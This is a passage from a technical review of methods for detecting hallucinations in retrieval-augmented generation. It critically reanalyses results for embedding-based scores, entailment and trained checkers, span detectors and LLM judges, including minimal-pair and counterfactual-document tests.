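The estimate also conflicts with the revision's AUROCs. If a detector has to flag 78% of grounded answers to catch 67% of hallucinations, its AUROC can't exceed 0.78 × 0.67 + 0.22, or about 0.74. The revision reports 0.81 for the combined detector, which averages the three scores, and 0.72 for the embedding score alone, which is just within the limit. If both versions used the same data and scores, either the 78% or the 0.81 is wrong for the combined detector.

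The revision also makes the judge's result less clear. It lists the 7% as the false positive rate at 95% coverage and gives the judge an F1 of 0.91. The test had 200 answers, and the reported confidence interval is consistent with 7 false flags among 100 grounded answers. A judge that also caught 67 of the other 100 would have an F1 of 0.77, below the reported 0.91. The judge probably does better than the embedding score on this benchmark, but these figures don't show by how much.

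*The Semantic Illusion* attributes the problem to RLHF, a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. According to the paper, the rewards favour answers that sound plausible, so the remaining errors are harder to distinguish from grounded text. This is possible, but the experiments don't compare the same model before and after RLHF, and the datasets differ in their tasks and answers as well as their models. The experiments also don't match grounded and hallucinated answers for word overlap, so they can't show whether the embedding score failed because it ignored meaning or because it followed wording.

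The recommendation not to rely on cosine similarity alone for safety is still reasonable. An AUROC of 0.72 suggests that the embedding score has some value as a first filter, especially since it takes about 4 milliseconds per answer and the judge takes about 1,800. The cost argument is weaker because the revision lists the judge at $15 per 1,000 answers, while the first version reports spending $0.02 on 200, or $0.10 per 1,000.

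### The case for measuring angles

Marin makes a more limited claim for embeddings. The Semantic Grounding Index (SGI) is meant to detect whether an answer engages with the retrieved text at all. It compares how far the answer is from the question with how far it is from the evidence:

SGI = θ(answer, question) ÷ θ(answer, evidence)

Here θ is the angle between two vectors, computed as the arccosine of their cosine similarity. If an answer is 60° from the question and 40° from the evidence, its SGI is 1.5. A value below 1 means the answer is closer to the question than to the evidence. Under Marin's semantic laziness hypothesis, a model that fails to use the evidence tends to stay close to the question's wording and subject.

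Angles obey the triangle inequality, which limits the values the index can take:

|θ(question, evidence) ÷ θ(answer, evidence) − 1| ≤ SGI ≤ θ(question, evidence) ÷ θ(answer, evidence) + 1

Suppose the answer is 50° from the evidence. If the question is only 10° from the evidence, the SGI must lie between 0.8 and 1.2, whether or not the answer is grounded. If the question is 75° away, the range widens to between 0.5 and 2.5. Marin therefore predicted that the SGI would work better when the question and evidence are far apart.

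The test used 5,000 question-answering examples from HaluEval and five encoders. Grounded answers had a mean SGI of 1.19 and hallucinated answers 0.91, with AUROCs between 0.776 and 0.824. The encoders largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.85. As predicted, the AUROC rose with the angle between question and evidence, from 0.721 in the third of examples where they were closest to 0.768 in the middle third and 0.832 in the third where they were farthest apart. SGI did better on long answers (0.893) than on short ones (0.771).

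Marin also reports each angle's contribution, measured with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two means divided by their standard deviation. The results raise a problem for the index as a test of grounding. Across the encoders, *d* ranged from 1.39 to 1.62 for the angle between answer and question, but only from 0.38 to 0.45 for the angle between answer and evidence. The complete index scored between 0.92 and 1.28, lower than the question angle alone for every encoder.

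The question angle can be calculated without the evidence, so it doesn't measure grounding. On this benchmark, it accounted for most of the index's success, and adding the evidence made the separation worse. Both angles have a positive *d*. If Marin subtracted the means in the same order each time, grounded answers were also slightly farther from the evidence than hallucinated ones, which would explain why dividing by that angle did not help. HaluEval's right and wrong answers can partly be told apart by their text alone, so the question angle may reflect how the wrong answers were written rather than a general tendency of hallucinating models.

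Nearly all the answers in the lowest tenth of SGI values were hallucinated, but so were about 65% of those in the highest tenth. Hallucinations must have been common throughout this sample, and the 65% figure would be lower for a system that makes fewer errors. Still, the results support treating a low SGI as a reason to check an answer more than they support treating a high one as a reason to trust it.

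Marin acknowledges that the index measures engagement with a topic, not accuracy. On 800 answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.478, slightly worse than guessing. The claim that the Earth's distance from the Sun causes the seasons and the claim that the tilt of its axis does are about the same topic, and the angles don't show which is right. TruthfulQA tests truth rather than grounding, so the result doesn't apply directly to hard negatives. However, a reversal such as "Birch acquired Acme" also keeps the topic and nearly all the wording of its source, so there is little reason to expect the index to catch it.

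Other stated limits are that the retrieved text must be relevant and that the best threshold may vary between subjects. Marin recommends combining the index with an entailment model, which checks for contradictions instead of a lack of engagement. Marin suggests that models stay near the question when they are uncertain, but calls this explanation speculative.

In a later paper, *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Marin (2026) narrows the claim further, dividing hallucinations into three types and considering only two of them detectable from embeddings. The third type, false statements that fit their context as well as true ones do, requires outside verification. Even for machine-written hallucinations, AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.99 within one subject area fell to 0.50 when detection was applied to a different area, so a detector tuned on legal questions could be no better than guessing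 on medical ones.

### A signal that changed direction

A detector could also use embeddings to examine relationships among several passages and sentences, not only the closest pair. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tried this on the question-answering portion of RAGTruth, which has 5,767 answers from six models. The results suggested that the same signal could indicate hallucination in one model's answers and its absence in another's.

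The method draws a graph for each answer. The question, each retrieved passage and each answer sentence longer than ten tokens become nodes. The program links the question to a passage, a passage to an answer sentence, or two passages when their cosine is at least 0.4. It then calculates

score = (coverage + support density + connectivity − isolation) ÷ 3

Coverage is the share of answer sentences linked to at least one passage, and isolation is the share with no link. Isolation is therefore always one minus coverage, so the formula effectively counts coverage twice. Support density is the average share of passages linked to each answer sentence. Connectivity is the share of answer sentences reachable from the question by following links. The score runs from −0.33 to 1, and a higher value should mean better grounding.

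Two answers show why the direction might depend on the model. Llama-2-13B answered a question about a phone's operating system by referring to a SIM card, which the passages never mentioned. Neither of its sentences had a link to the evidence, and the answer scored −0.33. GPT-4 answered a question about cleaning under a laptop keyboard in wording close to the passages but added an unsupported step, which no test designer had planted. The graph still scored that answer 1.00, or perfectly grounded.

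For the 875 test answers, Shen subtracted the mean score of each model's hallucinated answers from the mean score of its grounded answers. A detector needs this gap to be positive. The table also shows how the gaps changed with the cosine threshold for drawing links.

| Model | Answers hallucinated | Gap at 0.3 | Gap at 0.4 | Gap at 0.5 | Gap at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40.2% | +0.008 | +0.029 | +0.074 | +0.092 |
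| Llama-2-7B | 51.2% | +0.002 | +0.016 | +0.031 | +0.037 |
| Llama-2-70B | 32.4% | −0.022 | +0.007 | +0.027 | +0.041 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | −0.036 | −0.010 | +0.025 | +0.094 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.1% | −0.046 | −0.008 | +0.048 | +0.102 |
| GPT-4 | 4.4% | −0.057 | −0.038 | −0.023 | +0.019 |

At the paper's threshold of 0.4, the gap was positive for all three Llama models and negative for the others. Shen concludes that the Llama models' hallucinations tend to drift away from the evidence, while the GPT models' stay close to it. That would fit the keyboard example and be a serious problem for any embedding detector, because the meaning of a high score would depend on which model wrote the answer.

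But the reversal depends on the threshold. All six gaps were positive at both 0.6 and 0.7. Shen defends 0.4 as the only threshold at which the gaps for all the models go in the "expected" direction, but this argument is circular because the expected direction for GPT and Mistral is the reversal itself. The 0.4 threshold may instead be too lenient for answers that closely follow their sources, since it allows even a loosely related passage to supply a link.

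There were also very few GPT hallucinations to analyse. If the rates in the table held in the test set, GPT-4 had about six hallucinated answers and GPT-3.5 about eleven. Changing the score of one of six answers from 1 to −0.33 would lower their mean by 0.22, far more than GPT-4's gap of 0.038. The AUROCs at the 0.4 threshold were close to chance for most models (0.493 to 0.536 for the Llama models, 0.505 for Mistral and 0.456 for GPT-4). GPT-3.5 was the exception at 0.244, a clear reversal at that threshold, though from a small sample.

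Across all the models, the AUROC was 0.556. Coverage alone did slightly better at 0.589, so the additional graph measures did not help. Shen raised the overall figure to 0.669 by changing the sign of the scores for GPT and Mistral. Within each group, however, the AUROC was only 0.524 for Llama and 0.509 for GPT and Mistral. The improvement must therefore come mainly from comparing answers across the two groups, where changing the sign also separates answers according to which group wrote them. Shen presents the 0.669 as an explanation of the low overall score, not as a measure of the detector's performance. A developer using such a signal would need labelled answers from the model in use to choose the threshold and to check whether a high score indicates a hallucination.

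## Entailment models and trained checkers under the test

An embedding detector turns the claim and the evidence into vectors separately, then compares them. An entailment model processes both texts together, so it can relate each word of the claim to particular words of the evidence. In principle, it can detect that "Birch acquired Acme" reverses the buyer and the target, but HANS showed that the entailment models of 2019 mostly accepted such swaps. Later checkers use larger models and more varied training data, but they often must check a claim against a document of many pages instead of a single sentence.

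### From a long document to one score

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, tested six detectors on summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and research papers. Most such detectors can't process documents this long in full, so the researchers used a five-step procedure.

1. Split the summary and the source into sentences, and turn each sentence into a vector.
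2. For each summary sentence, find the *K* source sentences with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Add the *w* sentences before and after each of these to make a snippet.
4. Run the detector on the summary sentence with each snippet, and keep the highest score.
5. Average the scores of all the summary sentences.

SummaC, an older entailment method, has no retrieval step and compares each summary sentence with every sentence of the source.

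Shared wording can affect both the choice of snippets and the final score. In the earlier example, Acme agreed to acquire Cedar, but regulators blocked the deal. Given the claim "Acme acquired Cedar in 2021", step 2 will almost certainly pick the sentence about the agreement. If *w* is 0, the entailment model compares the claim with that sentence alone and may well accept it. Even if step 2 also picks the sentence about the regulators, step 4 discards its low score. If *w* is 1, both sentences are in the same snippet, so the model at least receives the information needed to reject the claim.

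Keeping the highest score also gives an ungrounded claim more chances to pass as the document gets longer. If a model wrongly gives such a claim a high score against 2% of sentences, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one high score is 55% for a document of 40 sentences (1 − 0.98⁴⁰) and 87% for one of 100. Retrieving only a few sentences may not help much, because the sentences most like the claim are also the ones most likely to produce these errors.

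The opposite mistake occurs when a grounded claim combines facts from distant parts of a document, so that no single snippet supports all of it. This may explain some very low scores in the study by Mujahid and colleagues. On expert-written summaries of the science fiction stories, the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck, a trained checker, had a mean score of 0.11 when *w* was 0 and 0.19 when *w* was 2. Scores can't be negative, so a mean of 0.11 implies that at least 78% of the sentences in the average summary scored below 0.5. The experts may have made some mistakes, but surely not in that many sentences.

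Wider snippets raised most scores, especially on the court judgments, where the score from AlignScore, another trained checker, rose from 0.36 to 0.64. Scores from the two versions of SummaC hardly changed. Mujahid and colleagues interpret the increase as an improvement, but they had no human labels to confirm it. A wider snippet also contains more text that an unsupported sentence might match by chance.

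Combining facts is difficult even without such narrow snippets. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck trailed the best language model most clearly on CoverBench and HoVer, two datasets whose claims require several steps of reasoning.

Some systems use only the beginning of the evidence. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), a comparison of detectors that run on an ordinary laptop, gives its entailment model only the first 800 characters, or roughly 130 words. The model can't use any supporting text that comes later.

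### How training data can teach word matching

The HANS models learned to rely on shared words from their training data, MNLI, and other datasets have the same problem. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) studies answers to questions about financial documents and measures the share of an answer's word sequences that also occur in the source. In earlier work on the same documents, the median was 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones. A checker trained on those answers could do fairly well by measuring overlap alone.

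For the new test, the researchers made hallucinations by editing correct answers. Mean overlap was then 0.321 for faithful answers and 0.271 for hallucinated ones, a gap less than a third as large as the earlier one. The comparison isn't exact, because the earlier figures are medians and the faithful answers changed too. But it shows how much the usefulness of overlap as a clue can depend on how researchers collect hallucinations. The paper's own detector classified 80.2% of these answers correctly.

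*How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* reports the opposite correlation in the question-answering and dialogue parts of HaluEval, where hallucinated answers overlap more with the source than faithful ones do. Its overlap detectors therefore treat high overlap as a sign of hallucination. A checker trained on HaluEval could learn that rule, and one trained on the original financial answers could learn the reverse, without either learning to judge whether the source supports an answer.

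Developers can reduce the problem by training on examples where word matching fails. Seo and colleagues report that the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck was trained on 14,000 examples from ANLI, a dataset of entailment problems that people wrote to fool existing models, and 21,000 examples generated by Llama 3.1 405B. Such a checker will probably handle swaps better than one trained on MNLI alone, though the training data alone doesn't prove this.

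Rao and Callison-Burch found that most examples in LLM-AggreFact require little more than finding a matching passage. The main exception among its nine datasets was AggreFact-CNN, where about half the examples required combining information from several places. Their one-billion-parameter verifier failed to combine information in 4.6% of the general-domain examples and was misled by shared words in 5.3%.

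These figures are weak evidence about other checkers. The analysis relies on GPT-4o-mini's explanations of its own verdicts, and another model might have explained its verdicts differently. Leaving out verdicts that disagreed with the official labels probably removed the hardest examples. The verifier learned from these explanations, most of which quote or paraphrase a matching passage. Its tendency to trust matching words could therefore come from its training, its small size or both. Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that a larger verifier might make different mistakes.

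The chart of reasoning types also calls for caution, because it counts 27,988 cases of direct matching, more than the 24,100 explanations analysed. Some explanations must count more than once, or the chart must cover a different set. The small verifier can also reach a correct verdict with a faulty explanation. In the example about the boiling point of water, it first equates 100C with 100F, then gives the right conversion and accepts the claim.

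### Minimal pairs in BUMP

Minimal pairs give more direct evidence about particular kinds of error. For BUMP, published in 2022, Ma and colleagues asked crowd workers to introduce one error into a news summary with the smallest possible edit. The workers produced 889 pairs. The researchers specified the type of error for 693 of them and let the workers choose it for the other 196.

The seven types come from four kinds of mistake. A predicate error gets the action wrong, an entity error gets its subject or object wrong, and a circumstance error gets the time, duration or place wrong. Each of these three can be intrinsic or extrinsic, which makes six types. The seventh is a coreference error, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. The researchers checked every edit by hand and had to correct the type assigned to 16% of them. Workers asked to add something new often used a word already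 in the article.

The table gives AUROCs for five of the twelve detectors on the pairs with a specified error. QAFactEval generates questions from the summary and checks the answers against the article. DAE checks grammatical links, FactCC was trained on errors generated by rules, SummaC compares pairs of sentences, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words.

| Error | Pairs | QAFactEval | DAE | FactCC | SummaC | ROUGE-2 |
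|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic predicate | 116 | 0.667 | 0.604 | 0.501 | 0.534 | 0.516 |
| Extrinsic predicate | 76 | 0.735 | 0.587 | 0.508 | 0.574 | 0.533 |
| Intrinsic entity | 128 | 0.777 | 0.701 | 0.629 | 0.580 | 0.531 |
| Extrinsic entity | 115 | 0.784 | 0.677 | 0.570 | 0.575 | 0.554 |
| Intrinsic circumstance | 82 | 0.713 | 0.637 | 0.619 | 0.572 | 0.519 |
| Extrinsic circumstance | 78 | 0.739 | 0.610 | 0.588 | 0.593 | 0.551 |
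| Coreference | 98 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 0.580 | 0.501 | 0.530 |
| All | 693 | 0.715 | 0.637 | 0.572 | 0.559 | 0.532 |

Most of the twelve detectors had an overall AUROC between 0.50 and 0.70. On QAGS-C, an earlier set of machine-written summaries of similar news articles, most scored between 0.70 and 0.84.

FactCC did best on intrinsic entity and circumstance errors, which resemble its training examples. The rules that generated those examples replaced names, dates and other numbers with others from the same article. They never replaced one verb with another, and FactCC did no better than guessing on predicate errors. SummaC was at chance on coreference errors, possibly because it checks each summary sentence separately. A sentence beginning with "he" may be compatible with the article even if the previous sentence makes "he" refer to the wrong man.

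Ma and colleagues conclude that intrinsic errors are harder to detect than extrinsic ones, as expected from the argument about shared words. The evidence is strongest for pair consistency, where ROUGE-2 ranked 77.7% of the extrinsic pairs correctly but only 57.1% of the intrinsic ones. The difference was much smaller for the methods that use entailment (88.9% and 87.4% for DAE, 74.0% and 70.3% for SummaC). By AUROC, DAE and FactCC did slightly better on intrinsic errors. Reusing the article's words therefore made errors much harder for ROUGE-2 to detect, but only a little harder, if at all, for DAE, SummaC and FactCC.

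The detectors that ranked pairs best were often poor at separating faithful from unfaithful summaries across different articles. BARTScore, the best-ranking detector mentioned earlier, measures how likely a summarisation model is to write the summary given the article. Its AUROC was only 0.601. CoCo, which measures how the summary's probability changes when relevant parts of the article are missing, ranked 90.8% of pairs correctly but had an AUROC of 0.564. Q², another question-based method, ranked only 65.7% of pairs correctly but had the second-highest AUROC, 0.642.

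Freely chosen errors were generally harder to detect. When workers had to make an extrinsic entity error in a report of a vault robbery, one changed the building's "elevator shaft" to a "staircase", and nine of the twelve detectors scored the original higher than the altered version. Only four did when a worker with a free choice changed the "communal" shaft to a "private" one, which conflicts with the article only because several businesses use the elevator. In another pair of examples, all twelve detectors were right when "urged" became "discouraged", but only eight were when "has signed" became "is considering signing". Ma and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the difference, so the examples don't show its average size.

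The difficulty of the edits is only one reason for the low AUROCs in BUMP. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original summaries may already contain errors. Comparisons within a pair remain valid because the edited version is still worse, but these errors make the "faithful" summaries harder to separate from the unfaithful ones. Human-written summaries also differ in style from the machine-written ones in QAGS-C. All twelve detectors are now old, so the results are better evidence of how a detector's design affects its mistakes than of how accurate current checkers are.

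### What makes an example hard

Instead of writing new claims, researchers can look for existing benchmark examples on which shared wording is misleading. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small neural network to predict whether people had judged a summary to be supported. It knew nothing about a summary except a few surface features:

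- how many pairs of adjacent words the summary shares with the source;
- what share of the summary's named entities occur in the source;
- how similar the embeddings of their sentences are;
- what share of the summary's words and sentences are new;
- how much shorter the summary is than the source.

The researchers then ran this shallow classifier on other datasets and sorted the examples by its results. An example was easy if the classifier's prediction was correct and among its most confident 80%. It was hard if the prediction was wrong but made with similar confidence. The remaining examples, on which the classifier's confidence was lower, were medium.

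Ramprasad and Wallace tested six detectors, including SummaC, AlignScore, an earlier version of MiniCheck and a prompted GPT-4o-mini. All six had a lower AUROC on hard examples than on easy ones. SummaC and QuestEval, a question-based method, declined sharply, while the trained checkers and GPT-4o-mini declined less on medium examples but still performed poorly on hard ones. Ramprasad and Wallace think this suggests that the detectors may rely on superficial clues.

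The comparison has the same weakness as comparing a paraphrase with a reversal. If the shallow classifier mostly treats overlap as a sign of support, the easy examples are mainly supported claims with high overlap and unsupported claims with low overlap, and the hard ones are the reverse. A detector that responds to both meaning and wording will therefore score very well on the easy examples and very badly on the hard ones, even if it could separate supported from unsupported claims of equal overlap. The drop in score is good evidence that wording influences the detector, but not that the detector fails to respond to meaning.

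Some hard examples may also be mislabelled. Suppose 67 of 1,000 examples have the wrong label, the rate Seo and colleagues found, and a shallow classifier is right about 75% of the claims, whether or not they are labelled correctly. Its output will differ from the label on about 233 of the 933 correctly labelled examples and 50 of the 67 mislabelled ones. Mislabelled examples then make up 18% (50 of 283) of those it appears to get wrong, the "hard" group, but only 2% (17 of 717) of those it appears to get right. A perfect detector would therefore score 82% on the hard group and 98% on the rest. If the classifier were right 85% of the time, the perfect detector would score only 71% on the hard group.

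Ambiguous examples can have a similar effect. Seo and colleagues inspected all nine LLM-AggreFact datasets that Ramprasad and Wallace used for testing, and 91 of the 900 examples sampled from them were ambiguous. In many of these, the document gave incomplete or indirect information, or a phrase had more than one meaning. The share of hard examples that are ambiguous could be higher or lower, because the two teams filtered the data differently. Rechecking the hard examples' labels by hand, without seeing any detector's verdict, would show how much of the drop is real. Label errors probably don't explain the whole drop, because they limit every detector on the same examples, yet some detectors dropped much more than others.

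### Corrections, rewrites and added phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace also ran tests that did not depend on this sorting. They used summaries containing errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with a small edit. GPT-4 then rewrote the faulty summaries in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as paraphrasing, simplifying or using synonyms. A good detector should score the correction higher than the faulty summary, and a harmless rewrite about the same as the faulty summary.

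SummaC, UniEval and AlignScore scores often changed too much in response to the rewrites, and for some detectors harmless rewording changed the score more than correcting the error did. QuestEval scores did not rise meaningfully after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores to sentences that had been reworded with a negation but kept the same logical meaning. In one example, Ramprasad and Wallace reworded a statement that an author had mistaken the date of a test to say that the author did not realise the test was on a different day.

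Most of the detectors also gave higher scores when GPT-4 added an irrelevant but accurate sentence from the source, and the increase was often as large as the one for correcting the error. Part of the increase occurs because the added sentence makes the error a smaller share of the summary. The increase shows that a whole-summary score is a poor way to find an error, but not necessarily that the detector misjudges individual claims.

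Phrases with no factual content are a clearer test. The researchers looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and chose "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document. Adding either one to a summary raised the scores of the entailment-based and trained checkers by about 0.10 to 0.15, roughly as much as a real correction. The effect was much larger than average in two selected examples. MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when "The document discusses" followed it. AlignScore's score for a claim about the UK release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 with the added assertion, crossing a threshold of 0.5.

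The phrases came from a search for words associated with high scores, so an arbitrary sentence might have less effect. They are somewhat realistic, though, since one hallucinated answer in RAGTruth begins with a similar assertion, "Based on the given passages, we can see that". Testing each answer with and without such openings would show whether they affect a detector in practice.

The prompted GPT-4o-mini was the most robust of the six in these tests, although it was less reliable when the document contradicted facts it had learned in training.

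Mujahid and colleagues repeated the rewriting experiment on long documents, with the newer seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Its scores changed very little, except when GPT-4o added negations that preserved the meaning, particularly in summaries of court judgments. Paraphrasing, negating or shortening the court summaries lowered AlignScore's scores, and UniEval had trouble with negation on all three datasets. Two versions of MiniCheck, built on different language models, therefore had the same difficulty with negation.

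MiniCheck's stability elsewhere is harder to interpret. Its mean score was already below 0.2 for the stories and research papers, so a rewrite could not lower it much. The effect of negation was clearest for the court summaries, which had means between 0.47 and 0.60. GPT-4o may also have changed the meaning of some summaries, and the researchers had no human labels to rule this out.

### Recent checkers and types of error

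Harmless rewrites test for false alarms, but a detector also has to catch real errors. Recent papers seldom report separate results for swaps, negations and additions. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.926 and 0.987 for MiniCheck on two versions of ScientistQA, a question-answering test, when it has the correct evidence. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), a trained checker, averaged 76.9% accuracy on HaluEval questions, or 82.2% with an extra verification step. A checker could score this well and still miss most reversals if the test contained few of them.

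Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) do separate the types of error in *InFi-Check*. They had language models write grounded claims about news and encyclopaedia articles, then introduce errors in nine ways. They also trained a checker, InFi-Checker, to find the evidence, name the type of error and suggest a correction. The table shows how often the version based on Llama-3.1-8B named the right type on 519 claims that people had checked. The counts for each type are derived from the published percentages.

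| Type | How the claim is made | Claims | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicate | change a relation, or state a forecast as a fact | 85 | 95.3% |
| Entity | swap names, or shorten a technical phrase until its meaning changes | 21 | 90.5% |
| Circumstance | swap details such as times or places | 29 | 79.3% |
| Coreference | swap pronouns, or give one subject the actions of two | 64 | 95.3% |
| Link between events | reverse a cause or an order in time | 30 | 86.7% |
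| Addition | attach an unsupported detail | 38 | 100% |
| No error | leave the claim as it is | 252 | 89.3% |

Additions were the easiest type, with none missed. InFi-Checker's result on reversed links is impressive because no general language model the researchers prompted correctly named the error type for more than 27% of them. But the test included only 30 such claims, so the 95% confidence interval for InFi-Checker runs from about 70% to 95%. InFi-Checker also reported an error in 27 of the 252 correct claims, a false positive rate of 10.7%. Naming the type is a stricter test than detecting an error, since a checker that flags a reversal but calls it an entity error gets no credit.

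InFi-Checker had a large advantage in this test because its training claims came from the same procedure as the test claims. InFi-Checker's balanced accuracy across the error types fell from 90.9% to 80.7% when DeepSeek-V3.2 alone wrote the errors. On FRANK, a set of real summaries with human labels, the version based on Qwen3-8B had a balanced accuracy of 77.2% at telling supported from unsupported summaries, compared with 93.5% for the same decision on the edited claims. GPT-5 scored 76.5% on FRANK.

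Bai and colleagues report that both the Qwen and Llama versions beat the specialised checkers on the edited claims, even when the only question was whether a claim contained an error. This is unsurprising given their training. On six other benchmarks, the Qwen version had an average macro F1 (which combines precision and recall for both labels) of 83.7%, compared with 81.4% for MiniCheck. The Llama version averaged 77.5%, below MiniCheck, AlignScore and two other specialised checkers. A checker can therefore recognise swaps and additions made in a familiar way without being better at judging the claims that systems ordinarily produce.

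### Finding the unsupported words

Span detectors mark the words that lack support instead of scoring a whole claim. *LettuceDetect* (2025) introduces one that reads the question, evidence and answer together and classifies each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. The detector uses ModernBERT, a language model much smaller than MiniCheck's. Yamada and Arase's detector, published in August 2026, uses the same base model but matches hidden words of the answer to the evidence. Its training rewards high similarity for supported text and low similarity for hallucinated text.

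The detector's confidence scores show how it catches some conflicts and misses others. In an answer about employment law, it flagged "twenty" where the passage had "four", because its confidence of 0.471 was below the threshold of 0.68. In the answer about pharmacists and lethal injection, it linked "urged" to the right word in the passage, "oppose", but accepted it because the confidence was 0.787. Yamada and Arase think the score was raised by the surrounding words, which were almost the same. When one of them checked a sample of words by hand, the detector had misjudged 32 of 41 conflicting words but only 12 of 71 baseless ones.

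The overall results can hide this weakness. The table compares the two detectors on question answering and summaries from RAGTruth. Precision is the share of flagged text that is hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated text that the detector flags.

| Detector | Questions: precision | Questions: recall | Summaries: precision | Summaries: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect | 66.9% | 62.1% | 60.2% | 35.5% |
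| Yamada and Arase | 40.9% | 82.7% | 42.8% | 38.0% |

The new detector's recall on questions was high, at 82.7%, partly because only 7.5% of the hallucinated text in those answers conflicts with the evidence. The detector found 14.0% of the conflicting text and about 88% of the rest. In summaries, where conflicts make up about a third of the hallucinated text, its recall was 38.0%. The larger share of conflicts explains only part of this difference, since the detector also found a much smaller share of the baseless text in summaries than in answers.

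LettuceDetect may be better at conflicts because it doesn't depend on a similarity score, but its overall recall doesn't show whether it is. A detector that found two thirds of the baseless text in the question-answering set and none of the conflicts would also have a recall of about 62%.

Conflicts are sometimes easier to detect than baseless additions. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) tests a detector that uses a language model's attention, which measures how strongly each word draws on the others. On RAGTruth answers generated from structured data, the detector found significantly more of the evident conflicts than of the baseless additions. How hard a swap is to detect therefore depends on the detector's design and the task as well as on the swap itself.

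## Language models as judges under the test

An LLM judge follows a prompt instead of learning the task from labelled examples, so it can grade news summaries and legal answers without retraining. In tests by Ramprasad and Wallace, harmless rewrites and empty phrases affected a prompted GPT-4o-mini less than they affected the trained checkers. But a general language model has also learned many facts about the world, and it may judge whether a claim is true instead of whether the evidence supports it.

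### From a prompt to a verdict

A judge's prompt contains the evidence, the claim, a definition of support and the form the answer should take. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) gives an example written for GPT-6 Astra. The judge may accept a claim only if the evidence states or entails every important part of it. The prompt lists reasons for rejection, including a wrong number, date or entity, a claim that is too broad, and an unsupported cause or detail. The judge must not use outside knowledge and must answer in one word.

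That list describes most of the hard negatives in this field. A judge given the list has been told what to look for, which could give it an advantage over one asked only whether the claim is supported. Results for LLM judges are therefore hard to compare without the full prompts.

Some prompts distinguish contradictions from missing information. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), one contradicted part is enough to refute a compound claim, but the evidence must cover the whole claim to support it. *LLMpedia* (2026) adds a strict rule, like the one in AVeriTeC's annotation guide, that missing information never counts as contradiction, because a judge without that rule tends to confuse the two. A test with only two labels can't reveal this confusion, because it counts both kinds of claim as ungrounded.

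Other prompts ask for a grade. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses a five-point scale, from "none is faithful" to "all is faithful". The Acme claim with the invented price might reasonably get "most is faithful", so the result would depend on which grades the evaluator counts as passing. An evaluator can also get a finer score by using the probability the model assigns to the word "supported".

The form of the answer affects AUROC. If a judge gives only two verdicts, many claims tie, and the formula reduces to

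AUROC = (share of ungrounded claims caught + 1 − false positive rate) ÷ 2

A yes-or-no judge that catches 80% of ungrounded claims and wrongly flags 20% of grounded ones has an AUROC of 0.80. A detector with a graded score could have the same rates at one threshold and still have a higher AUROC, because it also ranks the claims on either side of that threshold.

### Crossing support with truth

If all the documents in a test are accurate, every supported claim is true. Many unsupported claims are false, especially when the designer made them by reversing facts. A judge could then do well from memory, without using the documents. Documents about invented companies prevent this, but they don't test what the judge does when its knowledge conflicts with the evidence.

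To find out, the designer can vary whether a claim is true separately from whether the document supports it, just as the earlier design varied word overlap separately from support. One short document is enough: "Facebook acquired WhatsApp in 2014. Instagram acquired Facebook in 2012." The first sentence is true and the second is false, because Facebook bought Instagram. Swapping the companies in each sentence gives two claims the document doesn't support: "WhatsApp acquired Facebook in 2014," which is false, and "Facebook acquired Instagram in 2012," which is true. The table shows how four possible rules would judge the claims.

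| Claim | Supported? | True? | Accept if supported | Accept if true | Accept only if both | Accept if either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook acquired WhatsApp in 2014 | yes | yes | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Instagram acquired Facebook in 2012 | yes | no | accept | reject | reject | accept |
| Facebook acquired Instagram in 2012 | no | yes | reject | accept | reject | accept |
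| WhatsApp acquired Facebook in 2014 | no | no | reject | reject | reject | reject |

All four claims have a lexical overlap of 1.0, so counting shared words can't distinguish them. Only the two middle claims show which rule a judge follows. A judge that accepts whatever is true gets both wrong. One that requires both support and truth wrongly flags the claim that Instagram bought Facebook, while one that accepts either misses the unsupported claim that Facebook bought Instagram.

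If a second document reversed both sentences, as in the earlier pair about Acme and Birch, every claim would have one label with the first document and the other label with the second. The truth of each claim would not change.

### The counterfactual-document experiment

Ramprasad and Wallace ran an experiment of this kind with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs facts from Wikipedia with false versions made by substitution. Each false version comes with an altered article that supports it. The judge scored summaries in four conditions:

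- a factual article with a supported, true summary;
- an altered article with a supported, false summary;
- a factual article with an unsupported, false summary;
- an altered article with an unsupported, true summary.

The judge scored the unsupported summary higher than the supported one in only 0.2% of cases with factual articles, compared with 3.1% with altered articles. The average score gap between supported and unsupported summaries was also significantly smaller for altered articles (p < 0.001).

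Suppose that support raises a judge's score by *S* and truth raises it by *T*, whatever the other condition. The gap is then

factual article: *S* + *T*

altered article: *S* − *T*

*T*, the effect of truth, is half the difference between the two gaps. A judge that used only the evidence would have a *T* of zero, so its gap would be the same for both articles. In the experiment, the gap was smaller for altered articles, as it would be with a positive *T*.

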